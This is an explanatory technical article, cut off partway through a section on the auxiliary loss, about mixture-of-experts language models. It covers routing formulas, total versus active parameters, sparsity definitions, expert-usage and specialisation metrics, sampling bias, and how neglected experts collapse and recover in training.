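# Routed neural networks: whether extra capacity helps, and what the use of their units reveals

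## What is a routed network, and what counts as its capacity?

A routed neural network contains many interchangeable sub-networks and a learned function, the router, that picks a few of them to process each input. The others stay idle. Any sub-network that a router can select or skip is a unit (older papers use the word "module"). The main example today is the mixture-of-experts language model, whose units are called experts. One such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and activates 104 billion of them.

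A dense network uses every parameter on every input, so adding parameters also adds arithmetic. Routing lets designers add parameters with less extra arithmetic than a dense network would need.

### From one feed-forward layer to many experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, these vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block first applies attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others, and then a feed-forward layer, which transforms each vector on its own. In its simplest form the feed-forward layer computes

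$$F(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, of length $d$. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into $m$ intermediate numbers, the function $\phi$ bends each of them (for instance by setting negative values to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to length $d$. The $m$ intermediate elements are the layer's neurons. The block then adds $F(x)$ to $x$ and passes the sum on. The two matrices hold $2dm$ parameters, and each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so doubling the neurons doubles both the storage and the work.

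A mixture-of-experts layer replaces $F$ with $E$ separate networks $F_1, \dots, F_E$, called experts, which have the same shape but their own parameters. It also has a router, which in most models is a single matrix with one row $r_i$ of length $d$ for each expert. A token goes through the layer as follows.

1. The router computes a score for every expert, $s_i = r_i \cdot x$.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $T(x)$. This is top-k routing.
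3. It turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one:
$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in T(x)$$
4. The chosen experts run, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the original vector:
$$y = x + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i\,F_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k$ is 2, and the experts' scores for a token are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do not run, so changing their parameters would not affect the layer's output for this token.

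Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used essentially these formulas in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, but also added random noise to the scores. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) computed the weights over all the experts before selecting, and did not rescale them afterwards. In the example above, that would give weights of 0.64 and 0.23. Kimi K3's router, described in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), maps each vector to 896 scores and squashes each one separately into the range from 0 to 1. It then adds a separate correction for each expert, picks the experts with the 16 highest totals, and computes their weights from the uncorrected scores. An expert can therefore be selected because of its correction and still contribute little to the output. Such corrections are used for load balancing, the family of training methods that push a router towards using its experts equally.

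The router is trained together with the rest of the network. A chosen expert's output is multiplied by $g_i$ before it reaches the next layer, and the training signal reaches the router through that factor, as Shazeer and colleagues explain for $k$ greater than one. An expert gets no training signal from a token that the router didn't send to it. If the router used all experts equally, each would learn from a fraction $k/E$ of the tokens, which is one token in 48 for a layer that runs 8 of 384 experts. Routers don't use experts equally by default, and some routers end up sending few or no tokens to most experts, a failure known as collapse.

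The simplest way to describe what a router does is to count its choices. If $N$ tokens pass through a layer and the router selects expert $i$ for $n_i$ of them, the expert's usage share is

$$u_i = \frac{n_i}{kN}$$

The shares in a layer sum to 1, so under equal use each would be $1/E$. Dai and colleagues multiplied the share by the number of routed experts, so that an equal share equals 1. Both measures ignore the weights $g_i$, so a selection at weight 0.9 counts the same as one at 0.02.

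The network chooses experts separately for each token at each layer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Motif Technologies, describes 51 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 384 routed experts, of which 8 run for any given token. The model contains 19,584 routed experts in total, and a single token passes through 408 of them. Expert 17 in one layer has no special connection to expert 17 in the next.

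### Smaller experts and shared experts

Dai and colleagues observed that existing mixture-of-experts models often had only a few experts per layer, such as 8 or 16, and argued that each expert must then serve tokens with little in common. They split every expert into $m$ smaller ones and selected $m$ times as many, which leaves the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic unchanged but increases the number of possible combinations. For example, choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows 4,426,165,368.

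Their other change was the shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router. With $S$ shared experts $H_1, \dots, H_S$, the layer computes

$$y = x + \sum_{j=1}^{S} H_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i\,F_i(x)$$

The reasoning was that many tokens need the same knowledge, and without a shared expert, several routed experts would each have to learn and store it. Motif 3 has one shared expert per mixture-of-experts layer, and Kimi's model card for K3 lists two. A shared expert is not a unit in the sense used above, since the router does not choose whether to use it, and it has no usage share.

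### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all the parameters a model stores. Active parameters are those that take part in processing one token: the attention layers, the routers, any shared experts or ordinary dense layers, and the few routed experts that the routers chose. If the parts that always run hold $C$ parameters, and one routed expert from each layer adds up to $P$, then roughly

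$$N_{\text{total}} = C + E P, \qquad N_{\text{active}} = C + k P$$

Raising $E$ increases the number of stored parameters but barely changes the number of active ones, adding only a few rows to each router. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, went from 192 to 256 routed experts per layer between two generations of its model and kept active parameters at 33 billion. Based on the layer sizes in the report, 64 additional experts in each of the 60 mixture-of-experts layers contain about 169 billion stored parameters in total.

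The number of active parameters largely determines the arithmetic per token, though attention over a long text adds work that this number doesn't include. Total parameters are the usual measure of capacity. Shazeer and colleagues used "capacity" and "number of parameters" interchangeably, reasoning that the number of parameters limits how much information a network can absorb. But an expert that the router never selects adds as much to the total as the most frequently selected expert in the layer, so the total is better read as an upper limit on what the model could store than as a measure of what it learned.

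Idle parameters still have to be kept in memory in case they are needed for the next token. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, examined four large mixture-of-experts models and spread each over 32 processors. The largest took up about 49 gigabytes on each processor. Tokens also have to travel to whichever processor holds the chosen expert. In the paper's simulations, waiting on communication made up roughly 90 to 96% of the average completion time, although that figure includes traffic unrelated to the experts.

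### Two definitions of sparsity

Sparsity usually means the share of a model that stays idle, but researchers define it in two incompatible ways. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), which studies how the best degree of sparsity depends on the compute budget, uses the ratio of non-active to total experts, $1 - k/E$. The other definition counts parameters instead of experts, giving $1 - N_{\text{active}}/N_{\text{total}}$.

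Motif 3 has a sparsity of 97.9% counted by experts and 95.8% counted by parameters. For each token, it runs 8 of 384 experts in each routed layer, or 2.1%, but uses 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters, or 4.2%. The active share of parameters is twice the active share of experts because attention and the other fixed parts run for every token. Each routed expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 1,280, or about 15.7 million parameters. All 19,584 routed experts hold about 308 billion parameters, and the 408 that run for a token hold 6.4 billion. Routed experts therefore make up 98% of the parameters Motif 3 stores but only about half of those it uses on a token.

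The same calculation for Kimi K3, using the layer sizes in *GC-MoE K3*, gives a similar result. Routed experts contain about 2.7 trillion of the 2.8 trillion stored parameters, but only about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters.

| Model report | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts run | Share of routed experts run | Share of parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
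| *Kimi K3* | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| *Motif 3* | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The two counts can rank models differently. Kimi K3's predecessor also ran 8 of 384 routed experts, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), so it is exactly as sparse as Motif 3 by experts. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that 32 billion of the model's 1 trillion parameters are active (3.2%), so it is sparser than Motif 3 by parameters.

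Papers define sparsity differently, so readers have to check each paper's definition. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) takes a formula from the 2025 study on compute budgets but uses a different definition of sparsity in it. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) uses the word for the active fraction, $k/E$, so a lower "sparsity" means a sparser model. Unless stated otherwise, sparsity below means the share of total parameters that are inactive for a given token.

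### A short history

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed routed networks in 1991, long before large language models, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They wanted to prevent interference between subtasks. A single network that learns several different subtasks tends to learn slowly and generalise poorly, because adjusting it for one disturbs the others. They trained four or eight tiny experts and a "gating network", an early form of router, to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, the gating network gave effectively zero weight to all but two or three experts. The experts made up the whole model, and its answer was a weighted average over all of them, so the method saved no arithmetic.

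The saving came from a separate line of work in the 2010s on conditional computation, which means switching parts of a network on or off depending on the input. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, distinguish networks that drop some input tokens, networks that skip whole layers, and networks that activate only part of a layer, such as mixtures of experts. Research on modular networks developed at the same time but focused more on whether a network can learn to break a problem into parts. Shazeer and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2017. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two layers of a recurrent language model, had the router choose experts anew for each word, and varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while always running four. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters.

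In 2020, Google's GShard put such layers into a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion in 2025, and Kimi (2026) presented K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion. Among other 2026 models, Yuan and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters, with 6 of 384 routed experts used per token, and GLM-5.3 at 753 billion, with 8 of 256. Smaller models are often still dense. The K2-Horizon family has dense models from 0.9 to 32 billion parameters and mixtures of experts at 36 and 375 billion (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The larger mixture is labelled 375B-A23B because 23 billion of its parameters are active.

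Kimi K3 leaves more than 96% of its parameters idle at every token. This design raises two questions. The first is whether parameters that are stored but mostly idle make a model better, and at which tasks. The second is about the router's choices, which are easy to record and tempting to interpret. If we know which experts run and how often, what can we infer about what an expert computes or whether the network needs it?

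## How is unit usage measured, and what can a count show?

Take a layer that has four experts and runs one of them for each token, and a text sample that is half prose and half computer code. Three routers divide the tokens differently:

- Router A sends prose to experts 1 and 2 and code to experts 3 and 4, in equal halves.
- Router B sends a quarter of the prose and a quarter of the code to each expert.
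- Router C sends 70% of the prose and 70% of the code to expert 1, the rest to expert 2, and nothing to experts 3 and 4.

Under routers A and B, every expert has a usage share of 0.25. Under router C, the shares are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, so half the experts are idle. These shares don't reveal that A's experts divide the work by domain and B's don't. Researchers therefore need measures of how even the shares are, as well as measures that compare the shares on different kinds of input, which require labelled data.

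### Measures of balance

Usage entropy is a common summary of the shares $u_1, \dots, u_E$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{E} u_i \log_2 u_i$$

The entropy of the usage shares reaches its maximum, $\log_2 E$, when all shares are equal, and falls to 0 when one expert gets everything. It is 2 bits for routers A and B and 0.88 for router C. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) computed it layer by layer for two models with 128 routed experts per layer, where the maximum is 7 bits. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) uses a related measure, the effective number of experts, $1/\sum_i u_i^2$. This is 4 for routers A and B and 1.7 for router C, which falls below 2 because the two experts it uses have unequal shares.

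Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, defined expert utilization as

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\left(u_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

The part of an expert's share above $1/E$ adds nothing to the score, so a heavily used expert can't make up for an unused one. Router C scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, and routers A and B score 1. The rationale for the measure is that an expert that receives few tokens may stay undertrained, and the model then loses part of its capacity.

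Two older measures come from work on small modular networks. Collapse-Avg adds up the shortfalls, and Collapse-Worst uses only the least used unit:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{E}{E-1}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\max\left(0, \frac{1}{E}-u_i\right), \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - E\min_i u_i$$

The shortfalls always sum to $1-U$, so Collapse-Avg is just $1-U$ rescaled. For router C, Collapse-Avg is 0.67 and Collapse-Worst is 1. Collapse-Worst would be 1 for any layer with at least one unused expert.

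MaxVio looks at the most used expert instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, used it to monitor the training of a model with 155 billion parameters. It is the highest load minus the load under equal use, divided by the load under equal use, which in terms of shares is

$$\text{MaxVio} = E \max_i u_i - 1$$

Router C scores 1.8, since its busiest expert gets 2.8 times an equal share.

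These measures can give very different results for a large layer. Suppose 10 of 384 experts get no tokens and the other 374 share them equally. Collapse-Worst is at its maximum of 1, but utilization is 0.97 and MaxVio is 0.03. Whether such a layer counts as balanced depends on whether the concern is idle parameters or overloaded processors.

### Choices and probabilities

The measures above can start either from the experts that actually ran or from the probabilities that the router gave them. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, used probabilities. If the router gives unit $i$ the probability $p(i \mid x_n)$ on input $x_n$, their two entropies for a single layer are

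$$H_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big[p(\cdot \mid x_n)\big], \qquad H_b = H\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(\cdot \mid x_n)\right]$$

$H_a$ is the average entropy of the router's distribution on each input, and it is low when the router gives one unit most of the probability each time. $H_b$ is the entropy of the average distribution, and a low value indicates collapse. Kirsch and colleagues wanted a low $H_a$ and a high $H_b$, so that the router would concentrate its probability on different units for different inputs. The difference $H_b - H_a$ measures how much the router's distribution depends on the input. If a router gave each of four experts a probability of 0.25 on every token, both entropies would be 2 bits and their difference would be zero.

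Average probabilities can hide a collapse. Suppose a router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.28 on every token and the other three 0.24 each. $H_b$ is then 1.997 bits out of a possible 2, which suggests almost perfect balance. But if the layer runs only the highest-scoring expert, expert 1 gets every token and the entropy of the actual choices is 0. A high $H_a$ would reveal the problem. Bar Joseph and colleagues recorded both each expert's mean probability and the fraction of tokens for which it ran.

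### Measures of specialisation

To separate router A from router B, an analyst needs to know which tokens are prose and which are code. Let $p(d)$ be the fraction of tokens from domain $d$, and $u_{i|d}$ the usage share of expert $i$ on that domain alone. The mutual information between domain and expert is

$$I = \sum_d p(d) \sum_i u_{i|d} \log_2 \frac{u_{i|d}}{u_i}$$

Under router A, each expert that serves prose has a share of 0.5 on prose and 0.25 overall, a ratio of 2. The same holds for code, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and anyone who knows which expert ran also knows the domain. Under router B, all the ratios are 1 and the mutual information is 0.

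Router C also has a mutual information of 0, but its shares don't force this. A different router could send all the prose and 40% of the code to expert 1, and the rest of the code to expert 2. The overall shares would still be 0.7 and 0.3, but the mutual information would be 0.40 bits. Domain preferences can therefore be present in a collapsed layer and absent from a balanced one.

Routing purity, which Falke and colleagues introduced, is easier to interpret. It asks what fraction of an expert's tokens come from its most common domain, and averages the answer over experts:

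$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{u_i}$$

Here $f_i^d$ is the fraction of all tokens that both come from domain $d$ and go to expert $i$. Router A has a purity of 1 and router B has 0.5. The formula divides zero by zero for an unused expert, so purity is undefined for router C unless the analyst excludes experts 3 and 4.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, say that evaluations often confuse load balancing with specialisation. One of their own measures, Routing Specialization, partly shares this problem. It compares the shares on a single domain with equal shares, which equals $\log_2 E$ minus the usage entropy on that domain. Router A scores 1 bit on prose and router C scores 1.12, although C treats prose and code identically. Their Domain Isolation measure distinguishes the two routers. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's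 shares and those of the other domains, so router A scores 1 and router C scores 0. In their tests, three Qwen3 models from Alibaba scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 on both measures in every domain. On medical questions, for instance, the largest Qwen3 model had an isolation of 0.58 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.31.

All of these results depend on the labels, and a score of zero rules out only the kind of specialisation that the labels describe. Router B might send punctuation to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2, in both prose and code. Its mutual information with domain would still be 0, but with word class it would be well above 0. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses linguistic categories instead of domains.

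### Balance and domain preference in a large model

Router A has perfect balance and perfect specialisation, but it is an invented example. Kim and colleagues checked whether this combination occurs in practice in their 155-billion-parameter model, which has 128 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. They ran 200 prompts from each of several benchmarks (164 for one coding benchmark) and sorted them into seven domains: English, mathematics, code, Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each layer, they computed MaxVio on the pooled text and the mutual information between domain and expert as a fraction of its maximum. A value of 0.15 means that knowing the expert removes 15% of the uncertainty about the domain, not that one could guess the domain correctly 15% of the time.

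MaxVio stayed fairly steady through most of the network, apart from a local rise in the shallow-to-middle layers. Mutual information and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the shares of two domains with the average of both, rose with depth and peaked in the last layers. Code differed from the overall pattern in the early layers, while the non-English languages stayed close to it until the final layers and then diverged sharply.

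This is good evidence that experts can be used evenly overall while each is used much more for some domains than for others. It is weaker evidence about subject matter, because four of the seven domains are languages. An expert used more for Korean may be responding to the script or vocabulary rather than to the content of the questions.

### The same router on different data

If the text changes from half prose and half code to 90% prose and 10% code, Router A's weights stay the same and it still sends each token where it would have before. But its shares become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and utilization falls from 1 to 0.6.

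| Measure | Router A, 50:50 | Router B, 50:50 | Router C, 50:50 | Router A, 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage entropy (bits) | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| Effective number of experts | 4 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Expert utilization | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Collapse-Avg | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Collapse-Worst | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| MaxVio | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

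Mutual information also falls, because a sample that is mostly prose has less uncertainty about domain for the expert's identity to remove. Kim and colleagues avoided this by weighting every domain equally, however many tokens it supplied. With that weighting, router A stays at 1 bit. Purity is misleading in the other direction, since every expert under router B now gets 90% prose, which raises purity from 0.5 to 0.9 although no expert prefers prose. The experiments of Falke and colleagues avoid the problem because their domains are all the same size.

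The amount of text in the sample matters for the same reason. On a single prose document, router A uses only experts 1 and 2, so its utilization is 0.5, the same as router C's on the full mix. Over many documents of both kinds, router A's utilization returns to 1. Falke and colleagues always computed their measures over a full training batch because the results vary so much with the set of tokens.

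Kim and colleagues found that a change of training data upset the balance of unit usage in a real model. After pretraining the model on 10 trillion tokens, they continued training it on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Its routers use load-balancing corrections, as Kimi K3's do, and the researchers compared three ways of handling them during the second stage. Usage was most even when they kept adjusting the corrections. When they held the corrections fixed, setting them all to zero gave more even usage than keeping the values from pretraining, which suggests that those values had fitted the old data. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, was nearly identical in all three runs.

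Models with equally balanced expert usage can still differ in quality. Falke and colleagues trained several models with 9.6 billion total parameters. All of them reached a utilization of roughly 0.96, but their losses on held-out text differed. A balance score is useful for detecting neglected experts, but it is a poor guide to which of two reasonably balanced models is better.

### How much text does a count need?

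An expert that never appears in a sample may simply be rare. If its true usage share is 1 in 10,000 and the assignments are independent, the chance of missing it in 1,000 assignments is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

An expert that is missing from a count may still be in use, because a small sample can miss it. If a layer uses its 384 experts equally, 1,000 random assignments would miss about 28 of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing an expert that receives about 1 in 10,000 assignments, an analyst would need a sample of about 30,000.

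Real tokens are not independent. A document about tax law supplies thousands of tokens on one subject, so 100,000 tokens from a few documents cover far fewer subjects than 100,000 tokens from many. Adding more of the same kind of text doesn't solve this. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selects eight experts per layer using an importance score. Using a quarter as many calibration documents changed 8% of the selected experts, while switching to another type of text changed 22 to 30%. Anyone claiming that an expert is unused should therefore specify the text as well as the number of tokens.

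Small samples can also create specialisation where none exists. Even if two domains have identical true shares, their counts will differ by chance, so the estimated mutual information will usually be above zero. For $E$ experts, $D$ domains and $M$ independent assignments, the average excess is roughly

$$\frac{(E-1)(D-1)}{2M \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With 128 experts, two domains and 1,000 assignments, chance alone adds about 0.09 bits to the estimated mutual information. To check for chance differences, Bar Joseph and colleagues randomly split the text of one language into two halves and compared them as if they were separate languages. A real difference between Hebrew and English should exceed the difference between the two halves. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* uses a sentence-level permutation test, which repeatedly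 shuffles the labels and recalculates the mutual information to see how large it gets by chance. When researchers search thousands of experts for ones that favour a domain, a few will seem to do so by luck. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reduces this risk by identifying domain-related structure on one set of documents and measuring routing on another.

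Entropy estimates have the opposite bias and come out too low. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) records the top expert at each of 24 layers, with 16 experts per layer, and treats the whole sequence as a token's path. There are $16^{24}$ possible paths, so the entropy could be as high as 96 bits. But the sample has only 7.18 million tokens, so the estimate could not exceed 22.8 bits even if every token took a different path. The reported value for ordinary routing is 22.2 bits. A value so close to that limit shows that most tokens took rare paths, but it gives little information about the true entropy.

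Learning what an expert does with its inputs takes far more text than detecting that the expert is used. This matters for quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits and often uses sample inputs to decide how to round them. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that if an expert receives fewer tokens than the length of its input vector, the statistics that some rounding methods need are incomplete. Motif 3's experts take vectors of length 4,096, and under equal use each would run for one token in 48. The sample would therefore need about 197,000 tokens for each expert to receive 4,096. For an expert used a tenth as often, it would need about 2 million. *RTAQ* (2026) notes that an expert that receives no tokens provides no evidence, so the paper's method chooses 128 documents out of 1,024 to cover rarely used experts.

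### Use, contribution and necessity

Even an exact usage share measures only how often an expert runs. It does not measure contribution, which is how much the expert changes the layer's output, or necessity, which is how much worse the model performs without the expert.

One measure of contribution replaces counts with the sum of the routing weights, which the usage share ignores. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports this alongside the ordinary share. But an expert with a large weight can still produce a small output. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured how far the layer's output $y$ moves when they replace the output of expert $i$ with zero. Since the layer adds up its experts' outputs, the distance is

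$$\delta_i = \lVert y - y^{(-i)} \rVert = g_i \lVert F_i(x) \rVert$$

where $g_i$ is the routing weight and $F_i(x)$ the expert's output. To measure necessity they recorded the change in loss, which for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

$$\Delta L_i = L^{(-i)} - L$$

They then tested whether usage predicts necessity in three open models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by overall usage rate, removed the highest-ranked one, and recorded the change in loss. They restored it and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If usage predicted necessity, removing the more heavily used expert should increase the loss more. They repeated the test at five layers per model and with three other statistics, including the average size of an expert's output. None of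 the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a reliable effect.

Redundancy among experts explains much of why removing heavily weighted ones can have little effect on the loss. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, and removing the seven with the highest weights from one of the tested layers in the first ten raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to lowering that probability by about 35%. A larger change in a layer's output doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase in loss, either. Removing one expert changed the output 41 times as much in OLMoE's last layer as in its first. Engmann and colleagues found comparable growth in the Qwen model, but there the increase in loss was not concentrated in the same way.

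Their test compares experts that are already running on the same token, so it doesn't show that usage is irrelevant to the total damage from removing an expert. That total depends on both the average damage per token and the number of tokens affected. Suppose that, with router A on the 90:10 mix, removing expert 1 raises the loss by 0.01 on each token it processes, while removing expert 4 raises it by 0.2. Averaged over the whole sample, removing expert 1 raises the loss by 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045, and removing expert 4 raises it by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Removing expert 4 therefore does more than twice the damage, even though it is used a ninth as often. On code alone, where expert 4 processes half the tokens, removing it raises the average loss by 0.1, ten times the increase on the mixed sample.

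## Why do routers neglect some units, and how is that prevented?

An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. Experts start with random weights, so chance decides which ones the router initially scores highest on most tokens. Those experts improve, and the router learns to score them higher still, while the skipped experts stay as they were. If nothing counters this loop, it can end in collapse.

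The loop follows from how the gradient reaches the router. Let $a_i = F_i(x) \cdot \partial L/\partial y$ be the rate at which the loss $L$ rises as the layer adds more of expert $i$'s output. With weights computed over the selected experts $T(x)$, the gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} g_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j \in T(x)} g_j a_j\Big) & \text{if } i \in T(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

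Gradient descent raises a selected expert's score if its output lowers the loss more than the weighted average of the experts running alongside it. The gradient is zero for a skipped expert's score and parameters. The network never computes a skipped expert's output, so the loss does not reflect whether that expert would have done better.

A neglected expert can come back into use. Its score is $r_i \cdot x$, which can rise because $x$ keeps changing while the earlier layers train. The scores of the selected experts can also fall. The random noise that Shazeer and colleagues added to the scores also causes skipped experts to be selected occasionally.

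*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) reduced the problem to two experts, each of which could fit only a straight line. The target was a function that jumps at $x = 0$ and is close to a straight line on either side, so the best solution gives one side to each expert. The router learned this division when it started with little or no bias toward either expert. When Kiselev added a large enough constant to one expert's score, the router sent every input to that expert and the error rose. The bias caused this collapse even though it was unrelated to the task and the task clearly required both experts.

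### How long does a suppressed expert take to recover?

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) works out how fast a router can restore an expert whose probability has become very small. The equations describe a router that blends all experts by probability, with no top-k cut-off, so even a suppressed expert gets some gradient.

Take two experts, and let $p$ be the probability of the suppressed one. Let $\Delta$ be its advantage, meaning the rate at which the loss would fall if probability moved to it from the other expert. Then

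$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ enters twice. When an expert's probability is close to zero, the loss barely depends on its score, so the score moves slowly, and a given change in the score barely changes the probability. With $\Delta = 1$, rising from a probability of 0.01 to 0.05 takes about 42 units of time, while rising from 0.001 to 0.05 takes about 494. The recovery time grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting probability.

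With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If $x$ is the probability of the suppressed expert, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + x\big(1 + \lVert w \rVert^2\big)\Delta$$

Here $w$ gives the other experts' shares of the remaining probability, and $\Delta$ is now the suppressed expert's advantage over their weighted average. The covariance $\Lambda$ is positive when the other experts with the most weight also perform worst. Training then lowers the scores of those dominant experts, and the suppressed expert gains probability although its own score has hardly changed. If $\Gamma$ stays near a positive constant, the recovery time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\Gamma = 1$, the two climbs above take 1.7 and 4.0 units. If $\Gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $x^\alpha$, the time grows as $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, and if $\Gamma$ is negative,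 the probability keeps falling. An expert that is better than the average of the others may therefore still recover slowly, and changes in the others' scores can affect its recovery more than its own advantage does.

How long concentration lasts depends on how fast the experts learn compared with the router. Xu and colleagues found that when the experts are held fixed and the loss has fallen below a certain level, the router concentrates on experts whose outputs can be blended into the best available answer, and the probability of the rest tends to zero. If the experts learn slowly, the result is nearly the same over any fixed period. In the long run, though, every expert ends with a positive probability, however slowly the experts learn, because they eventually drive the error to zero and no gradient is left to push the router's scores further apart.

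That last result assumes that all inputs share one target and that training can adjust each expert's output freely. The guaranteed minimum probability is also smaller when the experts learn more slowly. A positive probability doesn't ensure that an expert is used, since under top-k routing an expert with a probability of 0.001 on every token would never run.

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a small transformer with six layers and eight experts per layer, two of which ran per token. They trained it on news text without load balancing or noise. They then lowered the average probability of a regularly used expert to between 0.005 and 0.04 and continued training for 1,024 steps. An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks. Recovery took 796 steps on average, counting experts that did not recover as 1,024.

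In a matched set of runs, the researchers removed the difference between the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a heavily used expert on the class of news for which the suppressed expert had its highest probability. Recovery then took 44 steps longer (95% confidence interval 31 to 58), so part of the recovery came from text on which the two experts' gradients differed. These experts had learned something useful before the researchers suppressed them. An expert that the router had ignored from the start would be less useful.

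### Reports of neglected experts returning to use

Zhang (2026), in *E = T · H/(O+B)*, reports that "dead" experts can come back into use. The main example is an image classifier with 16 experts, two active per image, trained with a load-balancing penalty on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. It had 12 dead experts at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), 7 at epoch 50 and 4 at epoch 80.

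Zhang counts an expert as dead if its usage share is below 1%, so a "dead" expert can still receive some images. At epoch 10, the same results list 12 of the 16 experts as active, so at least eight experts were counted as both dead and active. Zhang's standard procedure also assigns images to experts at random for the first 15 epochs. If this run followed it, the experts were still receiving images at epoch 10, regardless of the router's output. The fall from 8 dead experts at epoch 20 to 4 at epoch 80 is better evidence of recovery. On CIFAR-100, a simpler dataset, the number of dead experts returned to zero with or without the random phase.

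Zhang attributes the recovery to the penalty, which kept pushing the router towards the neglected experts. The paper also proposes a threshold for a combination of training settings, above which no expert should die, but the TinyImageNet run was above the threshold and still had dead experts. When the number of experts was doubled to 32, 25 of them were dead at epoch 40, leaving 7 in regular use compared with 9 in the smaller model. Part of the increase in dead experts may come from the definition, because the 1% cut-off is stricter in the larger model, where an equal share is 3.1% instead of 6.25%. These results come from a single author's small models, and they show that recovery can happen under a balancing penalty, but not how often it happens in a large language model.

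### The auxiliary loss

The most common remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. The standard form comes from GShard and Switch Transformer, two early mixture-of-experts transformers from Google:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

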